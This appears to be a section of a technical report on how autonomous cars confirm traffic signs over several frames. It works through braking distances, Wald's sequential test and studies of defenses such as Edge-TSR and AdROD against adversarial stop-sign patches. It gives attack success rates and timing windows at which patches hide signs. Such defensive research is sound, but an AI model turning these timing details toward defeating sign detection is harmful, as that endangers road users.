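Suppose a car at 35 mph first detects a stop sign at 45 m, the distance from which Wang and colleagues started filming. If it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it needs 20.4 m to stop. That leaves 24.6 m before it must brake, which it covers in 1.57 seconds, or about 31 frames at 20 frames per second. If it brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 m to stop and has only about 11 frames. The table gives whole frames for the same detection range.

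| Speed | Braking distance, hard / gentle | Frames at 20 per second, hard / gentle | Frames at 5 per second, hard / gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m / 18.4 m | 61 / 47 | 15 / 11 |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m / 26.4 m | 44 / 27 | 11 / 6 |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m / 36.0 m | 31 / 11 | 7 / 2 |
| 40 mph | 26.6 m / 47.0 m | 20 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

A hit count of three or four fits easily into most of these budgets at 20 frames per second. At 5 frames per second, a car cannot collect even three hits and still brake gently from 35 mph. A 30-frame vote, the longest fixed window that Kaur's team tried, uses almost the whole budget at 35 mph with hard braking and does not fit with gentle braking. Processing delay reduces the budget further, by two frames at 20 frames per second if the car needs 0.1 seconds to turn an image into a brake command.

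The budget also includes frames in which the detector misses the sign. At the YOLOv5 detection rates Wang's team measured for an unaltered sign, the car at 35 mph would detect the sign in about 17 of the 31 frames before the hard-braking point, but in only one or two of the 11 frames before the gentle-braking point. It could therefore hardly ever confirm the sign in time to brake gently, even without an attack.

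Detecting the sign from farther away helps much more than raising the frame rate. At 35 mph, a car that could detect the sign at 90 m would have 69 frames before it had to start braking gently, instead of 11. Doubling the frame rate instead would give it only 23, and the additional frames would show nearly the same views as the others.

### Speed limits allow a longer wait

A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the production cars that read speed limits displayed them only on passing the sign. If the new limit is higher, the car does not have to brake and can use frames from the whole approach. At 35 mph, an approach from 45 m gives about 57 frames, compared with 11 or 31 for a stop sign.

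If a sign lowers the speed limit, the car should slow down before reaching it. Slowing from speed v to speed u at deceleration a takes a distance of (v² − u²)/(2a). Slowing gently from 35 to 25 mph takes 17.6 m, which leaves about 35 frames to confirm the sign before braking. If the car confirms the new limit half a second after passing the sign, it will have driven about 8 m past it at the old speed. That may be illegal, but it is much less dangerous than entering a junction without stopping.

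The later deadline also changes which voting rule works. If an infrared display fools the classifier only beyond 10 m, a vote over the last five frames returns to the correct reading about 8 m before the sign. A car at 25 mph needs at least 10.4 m to stop, so this is too late for a stop sign. It is early enough for a speed-limit display that updates as the car passes the sign.

### Wald's sequential test

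A fixed window makes the car wait equally long for an obvious sign and a doubtful one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the number of frames depend on what they show. The designer first chooses two error rates: α, the chance of accepting a false sign, and β, the chance of rejecting a real one. Each frame then adds a score to a running total:

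score = ln(chance of this reading if the sign is real / chance of this reading if it is not)

The car accepts the sign when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). While the total is between these limits, the car takes another frame.

Suppose a classifier reads "stop" in 90% of frames of a real stop sign and in 20% of frames of something else. Each "stop" reading then adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, to a running total, and any other reading adds ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. If the target rates of false acceptance and false rejection are both 0.1%, the car accepts the sign when the total reaches 6.9 and rejects it at −6.9. Five "stop" readings in a row add up to 7.5, which is enough to accept. If one of the first five frames gives another reading, the car needs at least seven frames.

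Wald's test accepts a real sign after about 6.5 frames on average. To keep both error rates as low, a k-out-of-n rule needs 9 "stop" readings out of 15 frames, and the ninth arrives after about ten frames on average. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, Wald's test therefore accepts the sign 2.7 m sooner. No rule with the same error rates needs fewer frames on average than Wald's test, as long as frames are independent and the designer knows the probability of each reading.

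Raising α from 0.1% to 1% lowers the test's upper limit to 4.6, so four agreeing frames are enough. Under these assumptions, making false acceptances ten times rarer takes one more frame, or 0.8 m of travel.

Successive frames are not independent, however, so each score has to account for the previous reading. Suppose that after one "stop" reading, the next frame also reads "stop" 98% of the time at a real sign and 95% of the time at a false one. The first reading still adds 1.50, but each repetition adds only ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.03. The car would need another 174 agreeing frames, almost nine seconds, to reach the limit. If it ignored the correlation and accepted the sign after five frames, it would accept at least 16% of false signs instead of the planned 0.1%.

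An attacker makes these chances harder to estimate, because nobody knows beforehand how often a new pattern will produce a "stop" reading or how steady that reading will be. Wald's test also has no fixed maximum number of frames, so a car using it would need another rule for what to do if it reaches the last braking point without a decision.

### More frames or a changed view

A car could wait until the sign looks different before counting another vote, for example until the sign has grown by 25% in the image. If the first vote is at 45 m, the next ones come at 36 m, 28.8 m and 23 m. At 35 mph with hard braking, this gives four votes, compared with 31 if every frame counts. With gentle braking, the second vote comes right at the last point where the car can start braking in time.

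By comparison, the vehicle travels only about 3 m over five successive frames at that speed, and the sign grows by 7% in the image. A pattern that works in the first of these frames will often work in all five. If votes are taken at 45 m and 23 m instead, the sign is 44 pixels wide in the first image and 87 in the second, which is a much harder test for a pattern that depends on fine detail.

The viewing angle changes even later than the size. If the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the angle is 4° at 45 m, 9° at 20 m, 17° at 10 m and 31° at 5 m. Most of the change comes after a car at 35 mph has passed its last braking point.

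Kaur and colleagues suggest giving more weight to frames recorded near the sign. This makes use of the clearest images of a speed limit sign, but for a stop sign many of those images come too late for the car to brake in time. Spacing the votes out gives little protection against SysAdv, because its designers optimised it for the range of sizes at which the sign appears before the car has to brake.

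### Three labels out of five on a 26 km drive

Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR, the label-locking system described earlier, on a 55-minute drive through and around a city. They set it to lock a label when three of the last five labels matched with an average confidence above 0.6, and they set the margin for replacing a locked label at 0.05. Until a label locks, the system outputs the leading candidate, so a display can show a reading after one frame, while a braking system could wait for the lock.

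The small in-car computer handled about 16 frames per second and ran the detector and classifier on every third frame, or about five times per second. At the drive's top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about 4 m between detections. Collecting three labels therefore takes at least 0.6 seconds, or 12 m, and filling the window of five takes a second, or 20 m.

Mishra's team concludes that this is fast enough for signs that stay visible for two to three seconds, which is 40 to 60 m at top speed. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which the car only has to read before passing the sign. A stop sign must be read earlier, because a car needs 32 m to stop from 71 km/h even with hard braking. If the car first detects the sign at 60 m, it has time for seven detections before it must brake. At 40 m it has time for fewer than two, which is not enough to lock the label. The team saw a few failures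 at high speed, when signs left the view before the system had collected enough labels.

The temporal rule takes only 0.07 milliseconds, but detection and classification are slow enough that the system has to skip frames, which can delay agreement. In laboratory tests, processing a frame took about 31 milliseconds with no signs and 259 milliseconds with eleven. On the road, detection took 79% longer than in the laboratory, and classification took 60% longer. Confirmation can therefore take longer on streets with many signs.

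Skipping two of every three frames did not reduce accuracy. On recorded video, the system's F1 score was 80.5 with every third frame and 78.3 with every frame. One possible reason is that at 30 frames per second, five successive frames cover only 0.17 seconds, while five frames sampled at every third position cover half a second and show more varied views. With every thirtieth frame, the score fell to 28.5, partly because the tracker lost signs between frames.

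Waiting for three labels improved the readings. The full system reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for a version that locked onto the first high-confidence label. But a steady, confident error still passes. The classifier mistook a decorative blue board for a direction sign with 89% confidence, well above the level needed to lock onto a label.

### Stopping at an altered sign

*AdROD* tests confirmation delay and an attack together. Its defense randomly generates several slightly different detectors while the car drives, so a pattern that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. AdROD-I runs ten of these detectors on every frame. AdROD-II normally runs one ordinary detector and a tracker, and switches on the others only when a tracked sign disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

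In simulated drives, the car starts to brake after three detections within a short window, at least two of them in successive frames. It slows to 5 km/h and then stops at the line. Requiring three detections filters out brief false signs but delays braking. At 20 frames per second, the three detections take at least 0.15 seconds, during which a car moving at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m. At 5 frames per second, they take at least 0.6 seconds, and the car travels 6.7 m.

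With no attack, the car stopped safely at every tested speed from 20 to 40 km/h, whether or not it used the defense. The team then added a SysAdv pattern to the sign. A missed stop means the car never confirmed the sign, and a marginal stop means it stopped on the line or slightly past it.

| Speed and frames processed per second | Ordinary detector | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–35 km/h, 20 per second | Worsens quickly with speed | No missed stops | No missed stops |
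| 40 km/h, 20 per second | Over half missed, even with a slightly weaker pattern | No missed stops | A rare missed stop |
| 20–30 km/h, lower rates | Depends mainly on speed | Missed and marginal stops near zero | Missed and marginal stops near zero |
| 40 km/h, 5–10 per second | Depends mainly on speed | No missed stops | More missed and marginal stops |

The ordinary detector's results hardly changed with the frame rate, which is good evidence that more images of the same altered sign do little to help a detector that the pattern already fools. Using several different detectors helped far more, even at low frame rates.

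After losing the sign, AdROD-II waits three frames before it switches on the other detectors, and the car may then need more detections to start braking. From 20 to 35 km/h, AdROD-II still stopped slightly farther from the line than AdROD-I because it followed the sign more reliably once it was active. At 40 km/h, the delay outweighed this advantage and AdROD-I stopped earlier.

The researchers also varied how long AdROD-II waited in outdoor recordings of a printed SysAdv pattern. The attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames with a wait of one frame, 5.8% with three and 7.9% with five. A one-frame wait protects best, but it switches on the full defense at almost every momentary miss. On the team's in-car computer, AdROD-II processed 68.7 frames per second in normal driving and about 13.9 on average under attack. AdROD-I processed only 5.4, but it missed no stops in the simulation at about that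 rate.

The printed pattern did not hide the sign from the ordinary detector between 20 and 12 m, but hid it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. At 40 km/h, a car records about 14 frames between 20 and 12 m, so a car that committed to stopping after three detections would have started to brake before the pattern took effect, even without a special defense. Since the ordinary detector missed many stops in the simulator, the pattern must have worked from farther away there. AdROD-II is weakest against a pattern that works as soon as the sign comes into view, because the tracker then never has a sign to follow.

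Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, measured how long an attack on a small model car has to last. They placed a patch over the detected stop sign during the critical braking phase. With no defense, the car missed the stop or braked too late in 50% of trials when the patch lasted 0.5 seconds, 90% when it lasted one second, and 100% when it lasted three. The 0.5-second patch prevented detection for seven or eight frames.

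The attack failed when the patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, because the detector still found the sign now and then and the controller collected enough detections to stop every time. When the patch covered 90% or more, the attack always succeeded. A rule that adds up scattered detections can tolerate many misses, but one that requires consecutive detections might have failed even at partial cover.

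In trials without a patch, the model car took 0.16 seconds from the first stop signal to its stopping threshold. Under attack, it stopped properly in 5 of 30 trials, and those stops took 2.65 seconds. A full-size car at 25 mph would travel about 30 m in that time. The attack began only after the car had steadily detected the sign, so a controller that kept a confirmed stop sign in memory might have avoided many of these failures. Unlike this patch, a printed sticker cannot switch on at the worst moment.

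### What the car can do while frames disagree

If the frames still don't agree when the car reaches its last braking point, Edge-TSR can label the sign "unknown", but the planner still has to choose a speed. Most disagreements will have harmless causes, because altered signs are rare. Suppose one sign in 100,000 is altered, and a check flags every altered sign and 2% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each attack it caught, so the response to an alarm has to disrupt driving very little.

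Slowing down gives the car more time to decide. If the car at 35 mph starts slowing at 2 m/s² when it first detects the sign at 45 m, it has about 58 frames to decide instead of 31 if it brakes hard at the end, and about 31 instead of 11 if it brakes gently. It also reaches each distance at a lower speed, so it can wait for closer views of the sign.

With slight braking, a one-second false alarm slows the car by about 4.5 mph and brings a following driver who has not yet reacted 1 m closer. Braking at 6 m/s² for the same second would slow the car by 13 mph and bring the follower 3 m closer. It is therefore reasonable to brake slightly for a possible stop sign and fully only after confirmation. However, responding before confirmation makes it easier for an attacker to disrupt traffic, since making the frames disagree is easier than producing one steady wrong reading.

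Keeping the old state until the frames agree makes sense only for speed limits. If the new limit is higher, the car briefly drives too slowly. If the limit has dropped from 45 to 25 mph, the car keeps driving 20 mph too fast, and its braking distance is more than three times as long as it would be at 25 mph. The car could instead use the lower of the two limits until the frames agree, but misreadings would then slow it unnecessarily, and a disguised picture of a 5 km/h sign would need fewer successful frames to have an effect. For a stop sign, keeping the old state means driving on, which is what an attacker who hides the sign wants.

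Alerting the driver avoids unnecessary braking, but the driver's reaction time leaves less time to collect frames. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, a car at 35 mph that detects the sign at 45 m has to give the alert within about 0.07 seconds, or after one frame. At 25 mph, it has about 1.6 seconds, enough for a vote over 30 frames. With false alarms at 2% of signs, a driver who passes 50 signs a day would get about one needless alert a day and might start to ignore the alerts.

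If AdROD-II's additional detectors fail to recover a lost sign for some time, it issues a warning and then switches them off to save computing power. The warning can mean either a successful attack or a false alarm. By the time it comes, the car has used up part of its braking distance during both waits. A driver could still use the warning to check a speed limit, but at 40 km/h it may come too late to stop at a stop sign.
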